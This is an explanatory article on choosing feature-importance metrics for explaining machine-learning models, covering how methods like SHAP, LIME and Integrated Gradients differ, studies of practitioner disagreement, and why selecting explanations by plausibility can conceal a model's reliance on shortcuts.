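# Choosing a feature-importance metric to explain a model: criteria, comparison tests and the trouble with picking what looks right

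## What a feature-importance score is, and why two correct scores can differ

A feature-importance metric is a rule for scoring how much each input to a machine-learning model mattered to the model's output. Doctors use these scores to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis, and developers use them to find faults. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that dozens of these rules have appeared over the past decade. Two rules often give different scores for the same prediction, so anyone who wants to explain a model has to choose one.

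Here, a model is any function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn) and returns a single number. Each entry in the list is a feature, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the number returned is the score of one category, for example the probability that a photograph shows a wolf. An attribution is the list of scores, one per feature, that an importance metric returns for one prediction.

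In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a baseline, a second input b that represents the absence of the features. They use a baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the baseline supplies values for the absent features. For object recognition, the paper suggests a black image, for which the model's score is close to zero. Other baselines are possible, and they change the feature-importance scores.

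An attribution measures local importance, which is a feature's importance to one prediction. Global importance is its importance across a whole dataset. The two can differ, since a rare word may decide the prediction for one film review and count for almost nothing across ten thousand. Local scores can be combined into global ones. For text, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) adds up a word's absolute local scores over many documents and takes the square root of the sum.

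### Five importance metrics

The gradient is the slope of the output as one feature changes slightly and the rest stay where they are:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the input x

In a linear model, a feature's slope is its coefficient, which can differ from its contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slope for x2 is almost ten times the slope for x1. But if the investor put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, then x1 accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x2 for only $10,000. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives these contributions, and this product is a separate metric called gradient × input.

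The gradient also fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no importance, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

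Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

On images, researchers slide a grey patch across the picture and measure how the probability of the correct class changes. The resulting map depends on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues found that it centred on the main subject of their picture only when the patches were large. Occlusion is slow because the model must run again for every feature or patch.

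Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves the input along a straight line from the baseline to x, averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the distance the feature has travelled:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In the flat example, the single feature gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

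The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the calculation adds the features one at a time in some order, notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages that change over every possible order. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, then

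aᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They define v(S) as the output one would expect knowing only the values of the features in S, so the scores explain the step from the average prediction to the actual one. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, too many for most models, and software estimates the values instead. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does so with a weighted linear regression.

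LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the model near one input with a simpler one. The program switches features off at random, runs the model on each altered copy z, and fits a simple model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, σ is the width of the neighbourhood that counts as "near", and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. When g is linear, its coefficients are the importance scores.

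### One prediction, two attributions

Suppose a model computes f = 3·x1 + 4·x2·x3. Its output is 7 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0). Feature x1 adds 3 by itself. Features x2 and x3 together add 4, but only when both are present.

The slopes are 3 for x1, 4·x3 for x2 and 4·x2 for x3, so the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (3, 4, 4). Occlusion gives the same scores. Removing x1 lowers the output from 7 to 4, a drop of 3. Removing either x2 or x3 eliminates the joint term and lowers the output from 7 to 3, a drop of 4.

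For Integrated Gradients, every point on the line from the baseline to the input has the form (α, α, α). The slope for x1 is 3 along the whole line. The slopes for x2 and x3 are both 4α, which rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so the attribution is (3, 2, 2). The Shapley values are the same, but they come from averaging what each feature adds over the six possible orders. Feature x1 adds 3 in every order. Feature x2 adds 4 in the three orders where x3 comes before it and 0 in the other three, so its average is 2. By symmetry, the average for x3 is also 2.

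So although all four scores are calculated correctly, x1 is the least important feature under the gradient and occlusion and the most important under Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

LIME can rank either the first feature or the other two highest, depending on the neighbourhood width σ. If the fit has no complexity penalty and uses each of the eight on/off patterns once, with ordinary Euclidean distance, the scores are (3, 4p, 4p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). The scores approach (3, 4, 4) as σ shrinks and p nears 1, and (3, 2, 2) as σ grows and p nears one half. The top feature changes at a width of about 0.95, which has no special significance in the model.

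The scores differ because of the joint term, 4·x2·x3. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) break a model's output into independent effects, which one feature produces alone, and interaction effects, which several features produce only together. They prove that fourteen attribution methods all compute weighted sums of these effects and differ mainly in the weights. Occlusion gives the full interaction effect to every feature involved, so it counts the 4 twice and its scores add up to 11. The Shapley value divides the effect equally among those features. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to each feature's exponent, which matches the Shapley value here because x2 and x3 both have exponent 1. If the joint term were 4·x2²·x3, Integrated Gradients would give x2 about 2.67 and x3 about 1.33, while the Shapley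 value would still give 2 to each.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods on the function min(x1, x2) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients, their own method, attributes the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller number and sets the result. The Shapley value attributes half to each feature. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

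Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful attribution allocates each interaction effect exactly once, which occlusion does not do. This is a good argument if the aim is to divide the 7 points among the features. It is much weaker if the aim is to find the single feature whose removal would do the most damage, because removing x2 takes away 4 points and removing x1 takes away 3.

A single list of scores that served both purposes would be convenient. For every set of features one could remove, the table compares the actual fall in the output with the fall predicted by adding up those features' scores.

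| Features removed | Actual fall | Sum of scores from (3, 4, 4) | Sum of scores from (3, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| x3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| x1 and x3 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| x2 and x3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| all three | 7 | 11 | 7 |

No list of three scores gets every row right, because one number per feature is not enough to describe how features combine. To match the rows for x2 and x3 alone, each score must be 4, but to match the row for the pair, the same two scores must add up to 4. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that occlusion, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and two related methods predict every removal correctly only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores.

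Interactions do not always change the ranking. Deng and colleagues use a toy model that recognises a study room. Its output is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture. With all three objects present, the book scores 5 under occlusion and about 3.67 under the Shapley value, and it ranks first under both.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both attributions in the example describe f accurately, each in its own sense. An explanation can also look good without describing the model at all. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

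They invent a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. It is supposed to mark the parts of a text that were important to the model's answer, but it marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People who use the system do better at their task, because a sensible-looking explanation is a sign of a correct answer. Yet the marks have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers. A more ordinary case is a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. Its output will read well but isn't guaranteed to match what the model did.

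Ribeiro and colleagues report a real case of an explanation that was faithful but not plausible. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and which readers would not take as evidence about religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, while a version trained without many of these words reached 69.0%. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on such words, though it does not confirm LIME's exact scores.

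Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two qualities. A judge may be in the worst position when a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend comes with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

They ask for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. They do not expect any method to be strictly faithful on every input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They also point out that heat maps, which colour the parts of a text or image by attribution, rely on the assumption that those parts contribute independently of one another. Features x2 and x3 in the example break that assumption.

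### Two meanings of "metric", and the order of the work

The literature uses "metric" and "measure" for two different things. Lundberg and Lee offer SHAP values as a measure of feature importance, whereas Ancona and colleagues propose an "evaluation metric", Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the scores of any n features add up to the fall in output when those features are removed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a related confusion, in which different papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. It helps to use separate names, so that an importance metric scores features and a faithfulness test scores the resulting attribution by comparing it with the model's behaviour.

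The two right-hand columns of the table above come from importance metrics, and comparing them with the actual falls is a simple faithfulness test. The result depends on which rows the test includes. Over all seven, (3, 4, 4) is right five times and (3, 2, 2) three times, but if the test only removes all the features together, (3, 2, 2) does better. A test cannot decide what the scores ought to measure, because every test is built on an assumption about that.

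The first step is therefore to decide what the scores should measure. This includes which output to explain, whether to explain one prediction or many, what baseline to use, and whether the scores should divide up a total or predict the effect of removing a feature. The second step is to check each metric's mathematical guarantees, which can rule out some metrics without any experiment. For example, occlusion is unsuitable if the scores must add up to the output. The third step is to compare the remaining metrics using faithfulness tests on the actual model. The last step is to report the scores together with the choices behind them because, as Sarpong and Commey argue, every attribution method relies on assumptions.

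## How often methods disagree, and how practitioners choose between them

Practitioners often choose an importance metric without following these steps. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how data scientists recognise and handle disagreements between metrics. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies, who all used metrics such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two (88%) said they almost always apply several metrics to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they often run into disagreements. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so both shares may be lower among data scientists in general.

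Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that scores can't be compared across metrics, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP returns Shapley values. They compare the top five to ten features instead. To them, two attributions disagree if they name different top features, put them in a different order or give them different signs, or if they reverse the order of two features they care about, such as salary and credit score. One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same refused loan. A bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the interviewee was willing to trust the model's prediction only with the first explanation.

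### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which compares two attributions, A and B, for one prediction. Four of them look only at the top k features, meaning the k features with the largest scores regardless of sign. Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two attributions have in common:

|top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both:

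|{i in top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k) : rank(A, i) = rank(B, i)}| / k

Sign agreement requires a feature to have the same sign in both attributions instead of the same rank, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same rank. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement apply to any set of features the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

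Suppose two metrics, A and B, explain a predicted house price. A's top three scores are floor area +50, age −30 and garden +20, and B's are floor area +9, garden −6 and age −4.

| Measure, for these three features | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | Both name the same three features |
| Rank agreement | 1/3 | Only floor area has the same rank |
| Sign agreement | 2/3 | The signs for the garden differ |
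| Signed rank agreement | 1/3 | Only floor area matches in both respects |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | Age and garden change places |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 2/3 | One pair of three is reversed |

An agreement figure therefore means little without the name of the measure. It also depends on the number of features. If both rankings of n features are random, feature agreement averages k/n and rank agreement averages 1/n.

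### Disagreement by type of data

The researchers compared six metrics: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over points around the input. For metrics that rely on sampling, they used either enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores, or far more than earlier work recommended. So sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

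For data in tables, they used the records of 1,000 German loan applicants and 4,937 American criminal defendants. The defendants' records come from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and contain seven features, including age, race and number of prior crimes. The team trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk, then compared the five features that each metric ranked highest. Feature agreement was among the higher results, but it is a weak measure here because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and random rankings would average 0.71. Rank correlation, a more revealing measure, was negative on several defendants for 14 of the 15 pairs of metrics, which means that the two metrics ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

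The gradient consistently matched SmoothGrad well, and gradient × input consistently matched Integrated Gradients, but neither of the first two matched either of the second two. This is expected from their formulas, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes while the other two measure contributions, and slopes and contributions differed for the investor in the previous section.

The metrics disagreed much more on text. The model was a neural network that sorts sentences from news articles into four topics with about 91% accuracy, and each word was a feature. With k set at 11, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of metrics. Two lists of eleven words typically had about one word, or none, in the same position, though chance agreement would be lower still, at about 0.02. Feature agreement reached 0.61 between the gradient and gradient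 × input.

On images, agreement between methods ranged from strong to nearly zero. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, such as the outline of an object, and their rank correlation was about 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the amount of disagreement may depend on whether the features are regions or pixels. This is plausible, but their comparison cannot establish it because it used different methods for regions and pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model, which could explain their agreement, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on the tabular data.

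Krishna and colleagues describe the overall disagreement between methods as moderate to high, and slightly lower under measures that give partial credit for similar ranks. Sarpong and Commey cite them as reporting a median rank correlation below 0.5, but that figure does not appear in the text of the Krishna study.

### How people settle a disagreement

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to choose between conflicting explanations. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the two samples are not independent. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions, shown as bars for the seven features, and was told to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk. Participants said how far the two explanations agreed. If they saw any disagreement, they then said which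 explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends", and explained why.

In 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This does not show how often metrics disagree in general, because the researchers selected the cases. Their descriptions of the selection are also incompatible, since the main text refers to cases with high disagreement and an appendix refers to cases with the highest rank correlation.

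Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Three kinds of reason came up most often:

- One metric is better in itself, because of its theory or because its paper is more recent (33%).
- One explanation fits the participant's intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right choice for data in tables (23%).

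Intuition mattered more to the academics (40%) than to the participants from industry (26%). One academic relied on Kernel SHAP because "it better aligns with my guess, which is not necessary true". That guess is about what should predict reoffending, but the network may use something else, so choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. Another participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. If the network does depend on those features, that explanation is worth keeping even though it looks wrong.

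Citing tabular data is also a weaker justification than it sounds. Tree-based models, which are common for tabular data, have no gradients, so the researchers could apply only two of the six metrics to them, LIME and Kernel SHAP. But participants were looking at a neural network, for which all six were available.

The study's design probably encouraged participants to use rules of thumb. The researchers told them that a one-line description of the metrics was all they needed to know, and the task gave them no chance to test an explanation on the model. The researchers also did not check which explanation in each pair was more faithful, so the study shows that people chose for weak reasons but not that they chose badly.

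Participants' answers about their own work are better evidence of normal practice. Of the 19 who used explanations at work and answered the question, 14 said they encountered disagreements. Seven of those 14 settled them with personal rules, such as picking a favourite metric or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way of settling them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study's most prominent figure, that 86% of participants use ad hoc rules or are unsure, refers to 12 of these 14 people. Measuring faithfulness would not always have given a single answer either, because faithfulness tests can disagree with each other, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* discusses.

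Convenience also affects which metrics people use in the first place. Nine of the 19 preferred both LIME and SHAP, and three preferred LIME alone. They said these metrics were easy to understand, had standard software and worked on any model.

More recent interviews about explaining text models had similar results. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts at companies and universities between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based metrics such as Integrated Gradients. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's output to users or clients, and some wanted them to find faults. The experts valued explanations that were faithful and easy to understand, but 11 said their current methods did not meet their goals. Some found it hard to compare explanations from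 different methods because they had no benchmarks, and others complained of unmaintained software. Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common these views are, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages.

*Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* (Silva, 2025) describes a tool that displays several metrics side by side, with charts to help an analyst choose one. Ten people tried it and reported that the charts gave them enough grounds to choose a metric or to draw up a shortlist for a domain expert. Their reports are evidence that they felt able to choose, but not that they chose well.

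### When a disagreement is informative

One participant in the COMPAS study who answered "it depends" said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or understand how the model behaves near the input. Metrics suited to these different questions can give different scores without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

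Some participants proposed combining the explanations, which does not help when the metrics measure different quantities. For the model f = 3·x1 + 4·x2·x3 in the previous section, occlusion gives (3, 4, 4) and the Shapley value gives (3, 2, 2). Their average, (3, 3, 3), does not measure anything in particular. It makes the three features equally important, which they are not under either metric.

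A difference between two such metrics can still reveal something about the model if we know what causes it. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes such differences mainly to how metrics treat interactions between features and how they treat correlated features. In the example, occlusion and the Shapley value differ only in how they treat the joint effect of x2 and x3, so their disagreement reveals an interaction that neither list of scores would show alone. *XALIGN* (2026) also treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model's behaviour.

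*GRANITE* addresses disagreement between methods by dividing the possible inputs into regions where interactions or correlations have as little influence as possible, and explaining each region separately. If x3 stays at 1, for instance, the example model becomes 3·x1 + 4·x2, and occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give 3 to x1 and 4 to x2. However, the explanation then no longer covers the effect of changing x3.

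A disagreement is a sign of error when both calculations are supposed to produce the same quantity. For example, Kernel SHAP should match an exact calculation of the Shapley values if both treat absent features in the same way. If it doesn't, the likely causes are too few samples or a software fault. But two calculations with the same name may measure different things. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, points out that occlusion scores change with the settings used to hide parts of the image.

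Attributions may also disagree because they explain different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between metrics on one model from disagreement between models that make the same predictions. In the second case, each attribution may be faithful to its own model, and changing the metric would not necessarily remove the difference.

Disagreement may also be a sign that the prediction itself is unreliable. In case studies on seven datasets, Silva found that the model often performed significantly worse on the cases where metrics disagreed most. A follow-up on two education datasets found a strong correlation between the model's performance and the level of disagreement, but disagreement was unrelated to two measures of explanation quality. Based on this exploratory evidence, strong disagreement is a reason to check the prediction, but it doesn't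 show which attribution to trust.

Similar metrics can agree and still misrepresent the model, because they share the same weaknesses. In the previous section's flat example, the gradient gave the only feature a score of zero, and SmoothGrad would do the same if it averaged only over nearby points. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different metrics agree about them. This removes a source of confusion for users, but it changes the model, and the metrics could still agree on a wrong answer.

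## Why choosing the explanation that looks right misleads

In the study by Krishna and colleagues, about a third of the reasons people gave for preferring one explanation to another were based on intuition. Researchers who design importance metrics often use a more formal version of this standard, plausibility, which scores how closely an attribution matches what a person would have pointed to. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explainable AI (XAI) methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative evaluation, 62 (34%) used plausibility, the most popular of the review's twelve criteria. The review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), adds that researchers commonly show a few examples that look reasonable, which they may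 have hand-picked.

Jin and colleagues want researchers to stop choosing explanation methods by how plausible their explanations look. Their main objection is that the importance metric alone can produce a high plausibility score, whatever the model does.

### How researchers score plausibility

Jin and colleagues define plausibility as the similarity between two explanations of the same form, one from a person and one from a machine:

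P = similarity(human explanation, machine explanation)

The direct way to measure how reasonable an attribution looks is to show it to people and ask them. To avoid asking every time, researchers can collect human explanations once. For example, radiologists outline the tumours in a set of scans, or readers underline the words that make a film review positive. A program then compares each attribution with these marks.

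For images, let H be the set of pixels that people marked and A the set of pixels with the highest importance scores. Intersection over union measures how far the two overlap:

|A ∩ H| / |A ∪ H|

The overlap score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. An image is a hit if that pixel lies inside H, and the result is the share of images that are hits. For text, researchers compare a metric's ranking of the words with a person's, using the overlap of the top k words or the rank correlation from the previous section.

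The model f does not appear in any of these formulas, so it can affect the result only through A, which also depends on the importance metric. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that a program that traces the edges in a photograph would do well in the pointing game, although it explains nothing about the model.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility by comparing the explanation with the user's understanding of the model, whereas Jin and colleagues compare it with the user's knowledge of the task. By the first definition, an engineer who already suspected a fault in the model would find an explanation that exposed it plausible. The scores above don't measure this kind of plausibility, because a radiologist who outlines a tumour is describing the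 scan and may know nothing about the model.

### A scan with a hospital's mark

Suppose a classifier is trained to detect lesions in chest scans. Most of the scans with lesions in its training data came from one hospital, which prints its mark in the corner, and the classifier has learned to use the mark instead of the lesion. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

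In a scan divided into 100 squares, a radiologist outlines a lesion that covers ten, and the hospital's mark covers four others. Two importance metrics each highlight ten squares. Metric A reflects what the model relies on, so it ranks the mark's four squares first. Its other six squares have negligible scores and lie outside the lesion. Metric B responds to edges and bright patches in the scan, regardless of how the model uses them. It highlights eight squares of the lesion and two of healthy tissue, with its highest score on the lesion.

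| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion squares highlighted | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Intersection over union | 0 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Reveals that the model uses the mark | Yes | No |

Anyone who selects by plausibility will choose metric B. Doctors will then see the lesion highlighted and assume that the classifier has found it. The fault may stay hidden until the classifier is used on scans from a hospital that does not print a mark, and even then metric B will still highlight lesions.

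The general argument runs as follows.

1. An attribution depends on the model, the input and the importance metric.
2. When someone compares importance metrics on one trained model, the model and the inputs stay the same, and so do the regions that people marked. Any difference in plausibility must come from the metrics.
3. Choosing the most plausible metric therefore changes only the picture. The model still uses the same features and makes the same mistakes.
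4. If the model uses the features that people would use, faithful attributions look plausible. If it uses other features, faithful attributions look wrong.
5. So when a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful metric loses to any metric that highlights what people expect to see.

Wang and Wang summarise how a plausibility score treats the possible combinations of model and attribution:

| What the model uses | Faithful attribution | Unfaithful attribution |
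|---|---|---|
| Features people would use | High score | Low score |
| Other features | Low score | Uncertain |

In the top row, where the model uses sensible features, a plausibility score does separate faithful attributions from unfaithful ones. But people often want an explanation to find out whether the model uses sensible features, so they don't yet know if that row applies. An implausible attribution isn't necessarily faithful either, since an unfaithful metric can highlight nonsense.

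Step 3 would fail if someone kept the same importance metric and changed the model. Suppose the team crops the mark out of every scan and retrains the classifier. If metric A now highlights the lesion, its explanation is more plausible because the classifier uses different features. Metric B would produce the same picture before and after. Jin and colleagues think people often confuse changing the model with changing the metric. They accept that training a model to use the features people use can be worthwhile, and that its explanations will then look more plausible. They object to getting the same improvement by switching to an importance metric that makes the model look better.

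Jin and colleagues argue that two assumptions people naturally make when judging each other's explanations don't automatically hold for the output of an importance metric. When a doctor explains a diagnosis, listeners assume that the reasons contributed to the decision and that bad reasons make a bad decision more likely. With an importance metric, someone has to test whether the highlighted features affected the prediction and whether sensible-looking attributions accompany correct predictions more often than wrong ones.

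### Faithful attributions with low plausibility

Wang and Wang built a case in which a faithful attribution gets the worst possible plausibility score. They trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits and drew a box around the digit in each image. In a linear model, each pixel adds its value times its weight to a class's score, so the correct attribution is known exactly. The pixel with the highest attribution was always inside the box, so the pointing game score was 100%.

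They then changed the weight of the pixel in the top left corner, by the same amount for all ten digits, until that pixel had the largest contribution. Every digit's score rose equally, so the model's answers did not change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The attribution method was still exact. But the pixel with the largest contribution was now always the one in the corner, outside the box, so the pointing game score fell to 0%.

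The example is somewhat artificial because the corner pixel adds a lot to each digit's score but doesn't affect which digit the model predicts. If the analyst explained the difference between the scores for 7 and 1 instead, the corner would get an attribution of zero and the pointing-game result might improve. Part of the drop to 0% comes from the choice of output to explain. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 0% would have blamed an attribution method that was exactly right about the output it explained.

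A second experiment used untrained networks. Attacks on image classifiers make changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but cause the model to misclassify it. Wang and Wang reversed the direction of these changes so that they helped the model classify the image correctly. An untrained VGG-16 network correctly classified 0.1% of ordinary photographs and nearly 100% of the altered ones. A trained VGG-16 correctly classified 72% of the ordinary photographs.

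Wang and Wang explained both networks with Grad-CAM, an importance metric that uses an image network's gradients to draw a coarse heat map. For the trained network, the heat maps highlighted the objects in the photographs. For the untrained network, they looked much less sensible, even though its answers were right. This would lower Grad-CAM's plausibility score. But the untrained network had never learned what any object looks like and relied on invisible changes to get its answers right, so there was little reason for a faithful map to highlight the objects. Wang and Wang say only that the maps may be faithful, since the experiment did not test this directly.

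In their view, when a faithful explanation conflicts with human knowledge, the fault lies in the model, and the purpose of explaining the model is to find such conflicts. A plausibility score lowers a metric's rating for revealing them.

### Searching until one looks right

Practitioners who apply several metrics to the same prediction are more likely to find a misleading explanation that looks right. Take the classifier that relies on the hospital's mark, and suppose that each of six metrics independently has a 20% chance of producing a sensible-looking picture by accident. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the analyst has a 74% chance of finding at least one sensible-looking picture, even though the model ignores the lesion.

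This calculation assumes that the metrics succeed or fail independently, but related metrics tend to produce similar pictures, as the gradient and SmoothGrad did in the study by Krishna and colleagues. If the six metrics amount to three pairs of near-duplicates, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all six always produce the same picture, it is 20%.

Searching through metrics also makes a sensible picture weaker evidence that the classifier uses the lesion. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking the classifier is equally likely to use the lesion or the mark, and that a metric looks sensible 90% of the time if it uses the lesion and 20% of the time if it uses the mark. If the analyst chose a single metric in advance and it looks sensible, the probability that the classifier uses the lesion rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the analyst tried six independent metrics and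 at least one looked sensible, the probability rises only to about 58%, because that outcome is almost certain if the classifier uses the lesion and 74% likely if it uses the mark.

Testing on more images solves only part of the problem. A metric that looks better on one scan by luck will not keep looking better over hundreds of scans. But metric B highlights lesions because of how it works, so it will keep looking better than metric A however many scans the analyst adds. Some widely used methods are like metric B in that their pictures barely depend on the model's weights.

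### Evidence from brain scans

A misleading explanation does harm mainly when it influences people's decisions. Jin and colleagues looked for this influence in an earlier study, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans with a model's help and rated the plausibility of its explanations from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. After adjusting for the difficulty of each scan, the researchers estimate that a rating above 5 raised the chance of agreement from 77% to 94%.

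They describe this as indirect evidence. Agreement is a weak measure of trust because the surgeons had only two grades to choose from, so one who agreed with the model might have reached the same grade without its advice. The influence could also run the other way, since a surgeon who already favours the model's grade may judge its explanation more generously, and adjusting for difficulty does not rule this out. The significance test treats the 744 decisions as independent, although they came from 35 people.

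A second analysis compared 16 importance metrics. Jin and colleagues used five neural networks with the same design, each of which sorted brain tumours into two grades with an average accuracy of about 89%. Each network graded the same 74 test scans, which gave 370 predictions, and each importance metric drew a heat map for every prediction. The plausibility of a heat map was the share of its important features that fell inside the tumour's outline. The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if

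P − Pr(correct) > 0.75

where P is the plausibility and Pr(correct) is the probability that the network gave to the true grade. An explanation therefore had to look very good while the network was confidently wrong.

The metrics with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was 0.84 (p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵).

Much of that strong correlation follows from the definition. All 16 metrics were applied to the same networks, so Pr(correct) was the same for each and they could differ only in P. A metric that places more of its heat inside tumours on every scan will also do so on the scans that the networks got wrong. A metric would break this pattern if it were plausible on correct predictions and implausible on wrong ones, but the result suggests that the plausible metrics in this group did not separate the two well enough. The comparison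 also rests on few cases. The networks chose between two grades with 89% accuracy, so only about 39 of the 370 predictions were wrong, and only those could have misleading explanations.

Jin and colleagues also note as a limitation that the 16 metrics differed in faithfulness. The tendency might disappear if one removed the unfaithful metrics and then chose the most plausible of the rest. Five metrics, including LIME, SmoothGrad and an estimate of the Shapley value, had similar and relatively high faithfulness scores. Among these five, the more plausible metrics still tended to have more misleading explanations, but five is too few for a statistical test.

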